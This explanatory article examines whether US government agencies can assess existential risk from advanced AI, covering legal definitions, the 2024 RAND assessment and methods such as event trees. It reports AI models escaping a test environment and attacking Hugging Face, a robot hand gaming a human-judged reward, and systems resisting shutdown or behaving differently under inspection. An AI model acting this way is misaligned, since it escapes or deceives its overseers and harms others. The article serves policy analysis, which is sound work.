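# Can government agencies assess existential risk from advanced AI, and what would a federal duty to report on it require?

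## What does it mean for a government to assess existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or help people to cause it. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them. These models can write and debug software, analyse scientific material and, when they run as "agents", carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Some researchers who build them fear that later systems will escape human control. Other specialists think that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, or that the industry has oversold it.

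A government that assessed existential risk from AI would give its own judgement of how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how confident the assessors are. Officials make such judgements about floods and epidemics. Assessing AI is difficult from the start because American legislators have used similar words for harms of very different sizes.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

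In 2022, Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Its definition of global catastrophic risk is broader and includes events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Both definitions are now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. Many philosophers also use "existential" for a permanent collapse of civilization or a future in which people survive but no longer control events. Under Congress's definitions, those outcomes are global catastrophes at most.

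A third term in the same section, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is defined more broadly than its name suggests. A threat qualifies if it could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even if the damage isn't worldwide. Congress gave pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples. AI is covered under "emerging technologies" rather than named, whether the harm is intentional or accidental.

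Laws and bills written specifically for AI set the bar for "catastrophic" far lower. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025; the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

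- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, kept both numbers. It added cyber weapons to the first item and excluded falls in share value from the property damage.

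Extinction would kill some eight billion people, about 160 million times the California threshold. Neither text sets an upper limit, so "catastrophic risk" covers both a single incident that kills everyone and a chemical release that seriously injures 51 people. A reader cannot tell from the term alone which of these a company means. Both texts also exclude harm that builds up over years without any single incident, however large it becomes. A federal agency therefore could not assess existential risk by compiling what companies file under laws of this type.

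### Three routes to catastrophe

California's SB 53 and S. 2938, a bill before the U.S. Congress, together describe three routes to harm from AI: misuse, loss of control, and gradual damage to society. The state's legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the opening findings of SB 53. S. 2938 defines "adverse AI incident" to include weaponization by adversaries, loss of control, and slower damage to liberties and the economy.

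The most familiar existential risk from AI is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses a model to do harm that would otherwise have been beyond its skill. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gives two examples of abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments, and a system that finds software flaws for defenders may also help attackers exploit them faster. A cyberattack alone could hardly cause human extinction, so the argument that misuse could do so rests mostly on engineered pathogens.

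Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The argument that this could be fatal is that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it reach the goal, and that it may succeed if it is much more capable than its overseers. The fear of extinction from AI rests mainly on this scenario, but specialists disagree about what kind of thing they are studying. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the argument to a camp it calls "autonomous power", whose evidence is partly the measured pace of progress, especially in software engineering, and partly philosophical argument about goal-directed agents. A second camp treats AI as a "normal technology". Its members expect people and institutions to remain the actors that matter, and they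 look for problems in brittle systems and in staff who trust them too much. A third camp regards most of the grand claims as hype.

Gradual disruption happens without a single attack or escape. S. 2938 covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". In the extreme form of gradual disruption, called disempowerment, firms and governments hand over work and decisions to AI systems step by step until people have little say in how their societies run. Everyone might stay alive throughout. Disempowerment would then fall outside Congress's definition of existential risk, which is limited to extinction, even though it could well set back civilization. It would also fall outside SB 53, because there is no single incident.

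### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. At the time, Congress had passed no law to oversee AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety work, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

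Members of both parties reacted within a day or two. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, also describes a call by Representative Ro Khanna for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee, and talk among House Democrats of a select committee. The following week, senators were debating whether to let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI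 Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Others suspected a campaign. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that supports the President's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI; Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. In the same week, however, Cruz told a television audience that "this is scary stuff" and spoke in favour of a bill on catastrophic risks.

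On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two days later, President Trump responded on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He compared the fears to warnings about climate change and to the inquiries into his links with Russia, and said that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also argued that the United States must not lose an AI race with China.

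Later that month, Trump and several chief executives signed an accord that relies on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. At the start of December there was still no consensus on what a law should contain, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

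These exchanges gave members of Congress little help in deciding how worried to be. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction within ten years. Amodei had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but he stated no deadline and the outcome is much vaguer, so the two figures are not comparable. Trump's "hoax", taken literally, implies an estimate of about zero. None of the three statements included reasoning that an outsider could check.

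### Four different products

Hubinger's figure is a forecast. Public debate tends to run forecasts together with three other things that a government might commission or publish.

| Product | Question | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one model (a capability evaluation) | What can this model do under these conditions? | Whether anyone will use the ability, whether defences hold, what later models will do |
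| Intelligence threat assessment | Who might do harm, with what intentions and means? | How exposed the targets are and how much damage would follow |
| Risk assessment | How likely is the harm, how bad would it be, and how sure is the assessor? | What the government should do about it |
| Forecast | What will happen by a given date? | Often the cause and the route |

A formula from national security work, which the Federation of American Scientists use throughout *Converging Risks*, shows how the pieces fit together:

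risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the harm that follows. An intelligence assessment deals mainly with threat. A test of one model covers only part of threat, because it measures capability but not intention. Since risk is the product of all three factors, a model with alarming skills adds only a small risk if nobody can use those skills against a real target. Congress made similar distinctions in a 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to estimate likelihood and consequences separately and to forecast whether and why the risk will rise or fall over ten years.

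The formula suits misuse better than it suits loss of control. When an AI system is itself the danger, poor oversight is a vulnerability that also creates the threat, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the line between the two factors may blur. An analyst who multiplied them as if they were independent could badly misjudge the risk.

The September warnings illustrate how a test differs from a risk assessment. In one post, Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% but said the risk from present models is low, citing Anthropic's latest risk report. These claims are consistent because the report covers existing models, while his fear concerns a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves. His estimate could therefore stay the same even if every current model passed every test.

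A bad test result is as inconclusive as a good one. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, about as clear a failure of control as any laboratory test could produce. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* nonetheless reports Coxon telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. To get from either result to a probability of extinction, an assessor needs further premises about how fast capabilities will grow, whether safety methods will keep up, and what people will do in the meantime, and no test of a current model can supply them. This matters for legislation because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both center on developers' assessments of their own models.

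### Three tests and a prior question

To assess existential risk from AI, a government agency first needs a defensible method. A global AI catastrophe has never happened, and the systems that might cause one do not yet exist. Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand. The Federation of American Scientists notes that sceptics compare AI to cryptocurrencies, those who see it as a normal technology compare it to steam and electricity, and those who fear its autonomous power compare it to biological evolution or pandemics. Each comparison leads to a different estimate. If no method can overcome this problem, an agency may still do useful work by describing how a catastrophe could happen and identifying warning signs, but it should not attach a percentage to the risk.

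Even if a good enough method exists, a public body must pass three tests before its assessment deserves much weight. The first is expertise, which means having staff who can run or interpret evaluations of frontier models and judge a developer's claims independently. The second is access to information, because even excellent staff may have only press releases to work from. The danger that Hubinger described would develop inside a company, during research that uses AI to build better AI, possibly months before a product reaches the public.

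The last test is legal mandate, meaning that Congress has required a named official to assess the risk and report on it. A mandate does not by itself let an agency demand documents from companies, so an agency can have one and still fail on access. But without a mandate, the executive branch decides whether the work is done, and few agency heads will volunteer to study a danger that the President calls a hoax. S. 2938 would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress evaluations of existential risk within 360 days and update them at least yearly, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Congress has imposed a comparable duty once before, in 2022, for all global catastrophic risks together.

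## What happened when Congress ordered such an assessment?

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced an earlier version, which would have set up an interagency task force to study how well prepared the government was. The Federation of American Scientists backed that version in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, arguing that new technologies develop quickly and that their full capabilities often become known only years later.

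The assessment provisions that Congress enacted, now sections 822 and 823 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, assign the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster agency. They do not create a task force.

### What the Act demands

The two officials must coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of sixteen other parts of the government, including the President's national security adviser, NASA, and the Department of Transportation. For AI, the most useful participants are probably the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, whose institute develops technical standards for AI, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security and science officials. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence, although intelligence agencies routinely assess threats. The Secretary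 may add other participants and must regularly consult experts on each kind of threat.

The Secretary's first report was due by 23 December 2023, a year after the Act became law, with another due every ten years. Each report goes to the armed services committees of both chambers, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's transportation committee. It must cover nine matters, including how large the risk is over the next 30 years, whether it will grow over the next ten, what limits the assessors' ability to judge it, and which new laws would help them.

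The Secretary must estimate the likelihood and consequences of each specific threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but the duty to give expert estimates of the cumulative risk over 30 years has no such exception. Read literally, the law requires an estimate of the total even if nobody can credibly estimate AI's share of it. That would be hard to do if AI makes up much of the total.

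Neither section lets the Secretary demand documents, test results or access to models from a company, and neither requires anyone to publish the report. The lack of power to demand evidence hardly matters for natural hazards, because geologists and astronomers gather their own. But the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. The Secretary must explain what limits the assessment and whether more resources, programs or "authorities" would help. A department that could not get evidence from AI companies could therefore use that explanation to ask for the power to require it.

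Congress also wanted the assessment to inform emergency planning. Section 824 requires the department and FEMA to supplement federal operational plans with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The Act then calls for a national exercise to test the strategy.

### From the department to RAND

The department's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the analysis. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the centre under contract to give the department independent advice. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI has its own chapter because the team took the Act's phrase "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered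 synthetic biology under pandemics.

The title page lists nineteen people, two of whom, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, made up the AI team. The project reviewed unclassified literature. On 11 September 2023 it searched academic databases for English-language work published since 2013. Before anyone removed irrelevant results, one of the main databases returned 88 items on AI and catastrophe, compared with 251 on climate change and 178 on asteroids and comets. The authors later added some newer work. A literature review does not involve testing AI models or examining developers' internal records.

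The report came out at the end of October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline. A RAND newsletter dated 31 October, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), presented it as new. The federal officials whom the report thanks by name and affiliation worked at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services. The report adds that many others go unnamed, so the list is weak evidence about how widely the department consulted.

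The report's legal status is uncertain. Willis and colleagues describe their analyses as useful for informing FEMA's response to the Act, which suggests that the report was an input to the official response rather than the response itself. They also state that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. This disclaimer appears to be standard and is no sign that officials disliked the findings, since RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) contains an almost identical one. Even so, the Act calls for an assessment from the Secretary, and the published assessment commits only its authors to its findings. A separate report from the Secretary to the four committees would resolve this, but the RAND document does not establish whether one followed.

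### The chapter on AI

Willis and colleagues distinguish AI from the other five threats because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid kills by striking the Earth, but AI does its damage through something else, such as a weapon, a pathogen, a power grid or a bad decision. They therefore regard it mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. A malicious person may use it to cause a catastrophe, or an AI system with influence over something important may act against human goals.

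Much of the chapter explains how AI systems go wrong. A system learns to maximise a score, and the score rarely captures everything its designers want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Systems also fail when the world differs from their training data. Facial-analysis programs developed largely on lighter-skinned faces misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

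Attackers can cause failures on purpose, for example with stickers that stop a car's vision system from recognising a stop sign. Once a faulty system is in use, its opacity makes the fault hard to find, and retraining may hide the fault instead of removing it. On retraining, the authors cite a paper led by Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the warnings of September 2026. These mechanisms are well documented, but none of the cases came close to a global catastrophe. The authors look in five areas for how such failures could lead to one.

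The first is nuclear war. A badly designed AI system in the nuclear chain of command might cause a detonation that no human intended, but the authors consider this the least likely path. They think it much more likely that a faulty system would falsely report an incoming strike and a leader would retaliate. A government might also start a war because it put too much trust in AI's ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles in one attack.

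The chapter's evidence on pandemics is weaker than it appears. It relies heavily on a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In six hours, the system suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Chemicals do not spread from person to person, so the experiment is relevant to pandemics only by analogy. One of the researchers also pointed out that a molecule, once designed, still has to be made, which is a further barrier. The authors accept this and conclude that knowledge alone is not enough to produce a chemical or biological weapon.

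The assessment rates AI as about as likely to cause a global catastrophe through environmental damage as people are without it, "which seems high as it is", but gives no calculation. Its example of disruption to economies and infrastructure is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of a software fault. It argues that whether such a failure could grow into a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

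The last area is human disempowerment, which includes the loss-of-control scenario at the centre of the extinction debate. The chapter finds "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over in the next 30 years, calls the likelihood over a century unknowable, and describes the scenarios as thought exercises from philosophical circles. The two sources cited for the 30-year judgement are not about whether people could lose control of an AI system. One is an article on AI consciousness, and the other is a paper on whether sudden jumps in models' abilities are a mirage.

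According to an earlier chapter of the same report, low confidence in an outcome does not make it improbable, and the current understanding could easily change. By that standard, the AI chapter's finding of "no compelling evidence" shows that the literature of 2023 was too thin to support the takeover scenario, but not that the danger is small. A hurried official could easily misread it as "this will not happen before the 2050s".

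The report's broad framework leaves more room for concerns about disempowerment than this chapter does. Willis and colleagues count four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability, which includes people's control over their surroundings. They also accept slow harms as possible catastrophes, so gradual disempowerment would qualify even if everyone survived. But they assessed only the direct effects of each hazard, an approach that suits asteroids far better than AI, whose effects they describe as entirely indirect.

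Overall, the report concludes that the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe is "deeply uncertain". This is a technical term that Robert Lempert, a co-author of the report, helped define. It means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the important forces interact, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. The term applies to AI partly because AI could worsen other risks that are themselves deeply uncertain. For example, nobody has a credible probability for nuclear war, so nobody can say how much AI adds to it.

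The assessment is inconsistent about whether AI risk is growing. According to the AI chapter's overview table, the risks "will continue to grow" over the next decade, but according to the chapter's text, they might increase, depending on how seriously society takes safety, testing and regulation. The concluding chapter's table lists AI risk as "increasing", but the chapter's text puts AI in a separate group because the uncertainties make any change hard to determine with confidence. The most charitable reading is that the authors expect the risk to rise but cannot tell by how much.

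The entry on response and recovery is the least helpful to FEMA. The assessment marks it "not applicable" to AI because the pathways are so poorly defined. That is hard to reconcile with the assessment's main thesis. If AI's chief danger is that it makes pandemics and nuclear war more likely, then plans for responding to those disasters are also plans for AI.

### AI beside asteroids and volcanoes

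The report's statements of likelihood differ widely in form.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 30 m across | Once in about 100 years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Geological record, incomplete |
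| Warming above 4°C | Below 1% | Observations and models, less certain for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood; human decisions can change the risk quickly |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The supervolcano entry shows what Congress could have expected in the best case. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest of them about 26,000 years ago in New Zealand. From such records they estimate an annual probability *p* of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the return period is 1/*p*, or about 15,000 years. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one supereruption in the Act's 30-year window is

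1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. The same arithmetic for a 3 km asteroid gives about three in a million. Even these figures measure only how often the event happens. How many people would die, and whether civilization would recover, are much less certain.

Such a calculation is impossible for AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Global nuclear war has no precedent either, yet the nuclear chapter includes a table of forecasts made by others. In one study, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 4%. For extinction, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%, respectively.

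The AI chapter covers similar estimates more briefly. In surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5%; the figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2%. Another study of 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Willis and colleagues present these figures as an indication of what the AI community thinks and do not adopt any of them as their own estimate.

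### Why the authors did not focus on probabilities

A short section of the report defends this choice, first by arguing that the evidence is limited. Some of the six threats are entirely new, some have precedents only in the distant past, and others arise from processes that scientists understand poorly. Analysts can use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' probability judgements, but the authors expect it to fall short for very new risks. They say that they would have low confidence in a probability from any source "for the foreseeable future".

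The authors also argue that a single scale for ranking these risks, such as the common one of probability multiplied by consequence, would hide more than it revealed. Supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI arise from very different processes, and experts know about them in very different ways.

They asked the same questions about every threat instead of assigning probabilities: how the harm would happen, what it would do, how good the evidence is and what anyone could do about it. Researchers call this a storyline approach. It divides a long causal chain into links, so that readers can see which links are well understood and where an intervention might break the chain. Planners can also test a proposed policy against several stories without knowing which is most likely.

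This is a reasonable way to plan, and for AI it may well be the best anyone could have done in 2024, but it is weaker as an answer to Congress. The argument about comparison justifies not ranking AI against volcanoes, but it doesn't justify withholding an estimate for AI alone. The argument about evidence is stronger, but Congress asked the Secretary to describe uncertainties alongside the estimates, so a very wide range with a plain statement of low confidence would have met the request. The usual objection is that readers remember the number and forget the warning, and that a number in a federal report would carry more authority than the evidence behind it deserved. Whether anyone can produce a range worth publishing depends on the methods of estimation.

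The assessment also leaves unclear whether the problem is temporary. The AI chapter calls for research to reduce the uncertainty. The concluding chapter, however, states that "irreducible deep uncertainty" prevents reliable assessment of every threat except asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes. If the uncertainty is irreducible, the next report will reach the same conclusion about AI, however much Congress spends on research.

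### What Congress asked for and what it got

The following table sets the Act's nine required matters beside the published assessment.

| Required matter | In the 2024 assessment |
|---|---|
| Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years | The summary and conclusion say that risk is rising; they contain no combined estimate |
| Analysis of the most concerning threats, with likelihood and consequences where feasible | Six threats; numbers for some, a verbal judgement for AI |
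| Comprehensive list of threats, however unlikely | The six threats only, with scenarios for each |
| Technical assessments and lay explanations | A chapter on each threat, in a common format, plus a glossary |
| Limits on the Secretary's ability to assess, and possible remedies | A full account of uncertainty; the main remedy is research |
| Ten-year forecast, qualitative and quantitative | A direction and reasons for each threat; no figures in the trend table |
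| Proposals for better continuing assessment | General advice on monitoring, scenarios and exercises |
| Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | None among the five recommendations |
| Other matters the Secretary thinks appropriate | Options for reducing each risk, and a discussion of how the risks interact |

The report's most serious omission is the cumulative estimate, the one item for which Congress allowed no exception. RAND may not be to blame, because the department may have narrowed the task before RAND began. The report lists the activities RAND undertook to provide what FEMA had requested, and the list includes neither a cumulative estimate nor recommendations for legislation.

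Willis and colleagues assessed only six threats, writing that the Act "narrowly identified" them. In the Act, however, these six are examples, and Congress asked for a comprehensive list that included very unlikely dangers. Willis and colleagues use severe solar storms, which could disable electric grids, to illustrate their framework for managing risk, but do not assess them. They also advise the government to keep scanning for new threats.

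For AI, the most serious gap is in the item on limits and remedies, where Congress had asked what new authorities might improve the assessment. The report's five recommendations call for comprehensive risk assessments, federally funded research, planning where the evidence is adequate, international dialogue and strategies that can cope with uncertainty. These are sensible, but none would give an assessor access to the unpublished evidence that companies hold about their own models. The recommendations also don't specify which federal office should keep the assessment going. A legislator who read the AI chapter would learn that the evidence is poor, but not how much better it might be if the government could ask for more.

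### Reception and the ten-year interval

In an early review titled *Global Existential Risks*, the science policy writer Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) called the report "well done" and an "excellent starting point" for discussion. He focused mainly on climate change, which the report does not identify as an existential risk, and quoted at length from its finding that no published study suggests deaths from climate change on a catastrophic scale. He mentioned AI only as one of the six topics. He concluded more generally that people focus too much on familiar dangers and too little on new ones. His example was pandemics, but the lesson would apply at least as well to AI.

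Pielke presented the report as the first assessment of its kind "by the U.S. government", despite the disclaimer. He also thought its independence made it better. In a footnote, he contrasted it with the National Climate Assessment, which he said the White House had organised under heavy influence from political appointees and activist groups. RAND's team worked well outside the appointees' influence.

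Analysts at a contractor can report an unwelcome finding with less fear of the department's leadership, which matters more when a President calls the danger a hoax. But because they work outside the department, it can more easily ignore the result. No Secretary has to defend the finding that AI's dangers are deeply uncertain, or explain to a committee what the department will do about it. Congress could keep the analysts independent and still require the Secretary to respond in writing to each conclusion.

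Pielke also recommended an update every year or two. The Act requires one only every ten years, and the next report is due in December 2033. That interval does no harm for volcanoes, since the report expects no change in that risk, but it is far too long for AI. The AI chapter's examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, both now several generations old, and its precedent for an AI system that is hard to shut down is a 1989 paper on computer worms. The chapter also predates the Hugging Face attack by well over a year.

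## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

According to the 2024 assessment, any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would probably deserve low confidence, whatever its source. Whether a later assessor could do better depends on the method. The available methods all fail for AI, for different reasons, but some are useful even when the probability they produce is not.

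### Counting past events

The simplest method is to divide the number of past disasters by the length of the record, as geologists do for supereruptions. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on assessing the risks of frontier AI, give the estimate as

λ = N / T

where *N* is the number of events, *T* is the length of the record and λ is the rate. The variance of the estimate is λ / *T*. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so *N* is zero, and the formulas give a risk of zero with a variance of zero. An analyst who trusted them would be certain that nothing could go wrong.

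Laplace's rule of succession estimates yearly risk by adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary year without a disaster to the record. If *N* disasters have occurred in *T* years, the estimate is (*N* + 1) / (*T* + 2). For AI, the result depends almost entirely on when the record starts. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual founding date of the field, gives 70 years without a disaster and a risk of 1/72, or about 1.4% a year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four such years and a risk of 1/6, or about 17% a year.

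A longer record would help only a little, because next year's models may have abilities that this year's lack. The safety of old models is therefore weak evidence about new ones. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen.

According to the same paper, other fields can count harms because institutions developed the means to do so. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count harm from drugs. Doctors can confirm a liver injury with a laboratory test, but there is no agreed test for whether a company nearly lost control of an AI system. A government could start collecting reports of such near misses now. The reports would show how often the early stages of an accident occur, but not how often those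 stages lead to a catastrophe.

### Event trees

When a disaster has no record, engineers divide it into steps and estimate each one separately. This is an event tree. The analyst multiplies the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

The method requires a specific path to disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that most warnings about extinction are vague and do not trace a path from current systems to a global threat. Chin maps such paths for six kinds of risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences, but does not intend the maps to produce probabilities.

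The following example shows what happens when someone adds them. All the numbers are invented.

| Step, given the steps before it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a system far more capable than its overseers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The system acts against its operators' wishes | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| People fail to stop it in time | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Everyone dies as a result | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | **0.000000001** | **0.1125** |

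The product ranges from one in a billion to about 11%. Each step is uncertain by a factor of at most 500, but the product is uncertain by a factor of more than 100 million. Taking the middle of each range does not solve the problem, because the estimate depends on how the middle is defined. Ordinary averages give a product of about 0.8%, while midpoints on a logarithmic scale give about 1 in 94,000.

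The last step needs its own row because a collapse of civilization does not imply extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a process that devastated the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to eliminate all the survivors. Without the last step, the invented numbers give a probability of between one in a million and 22.5% for an irreversible loss of control. An agency that reported only the probability of extinction, or only that of an irreversible loss of control, could badly mislead Congress about the other.

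Event trees also have two faults that more accurate probabilities would not fix. Analysts can include only the routes to catastrophe that someone has thought of, so the total is too low if others exist. The steps may also share a cause. Suppose half of possible futures are careless, with a 40% chance of a hostile system and a 40% chance of failing to stop it, while in the other half both chances are 1%. The average chance of each step is 20.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 4.2%. The correct answer is about 8%, because the two failures tend to occur in the same futures.

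Some harms have no clear sequence of steps. Chin distinguishes linear pathways from non-linear ones, in which small faults interact through feedback loops and cascades. Chin draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that such accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to draw as a tree, since nobody could say which delegated decision was the first step.

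A tree still shows where more knowledge would help most. If research narrowed the range of estimates for the second step in the example from a factor of 500 to a factor of five, the range of the product would shrink by a factor of 100. Narrowing the range for the first step could shrink it by a factor of nine at most. That is a reason to study whether models act against their operators before trying to settle when very capable systems will arrive.

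### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators have already tried to use event trees for a disaster without precedent. In October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen. No large water-cooled power reactor in the United States had suffered a meltdown, so his team traced possible accidents through event trees. They combined these with fault trees, which start from a failure, such as a pump that does not run, and work back to its possible causes. Pumps, valves and switches had failed often enough in industry for the team to estimate many of the probabilities it needed.

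The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission asked a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine them.

In its 1978 report, the Lewis group endorsed the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that the stated error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were often thin, and analysts had trouble accounting for human behaviour and common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. The group also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of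 the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as larger sources of risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators were then focused on, so its ranking of the risks had held up better than its estimate of the total. The commission returned to the method and in 1990 published a study of five plants that relied on structured expert judgement and showed the uncertainties much more fully. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such analysis alongside its traditional engineering rules.

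An agency assessing AI could likewise publish the tree, treat the total with suspicion and revise both. But it would start from a worse position than Rasmussen, who had failure rates for the parts, because nobody has a failure rate for the goals of a system that does not yet exist. A sufficiently capable AI system might also change its behaviour because it is being inspected, which a pump does not do.

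### Asking experts

Where data are missing, analysts can ask specialists for their judgement. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

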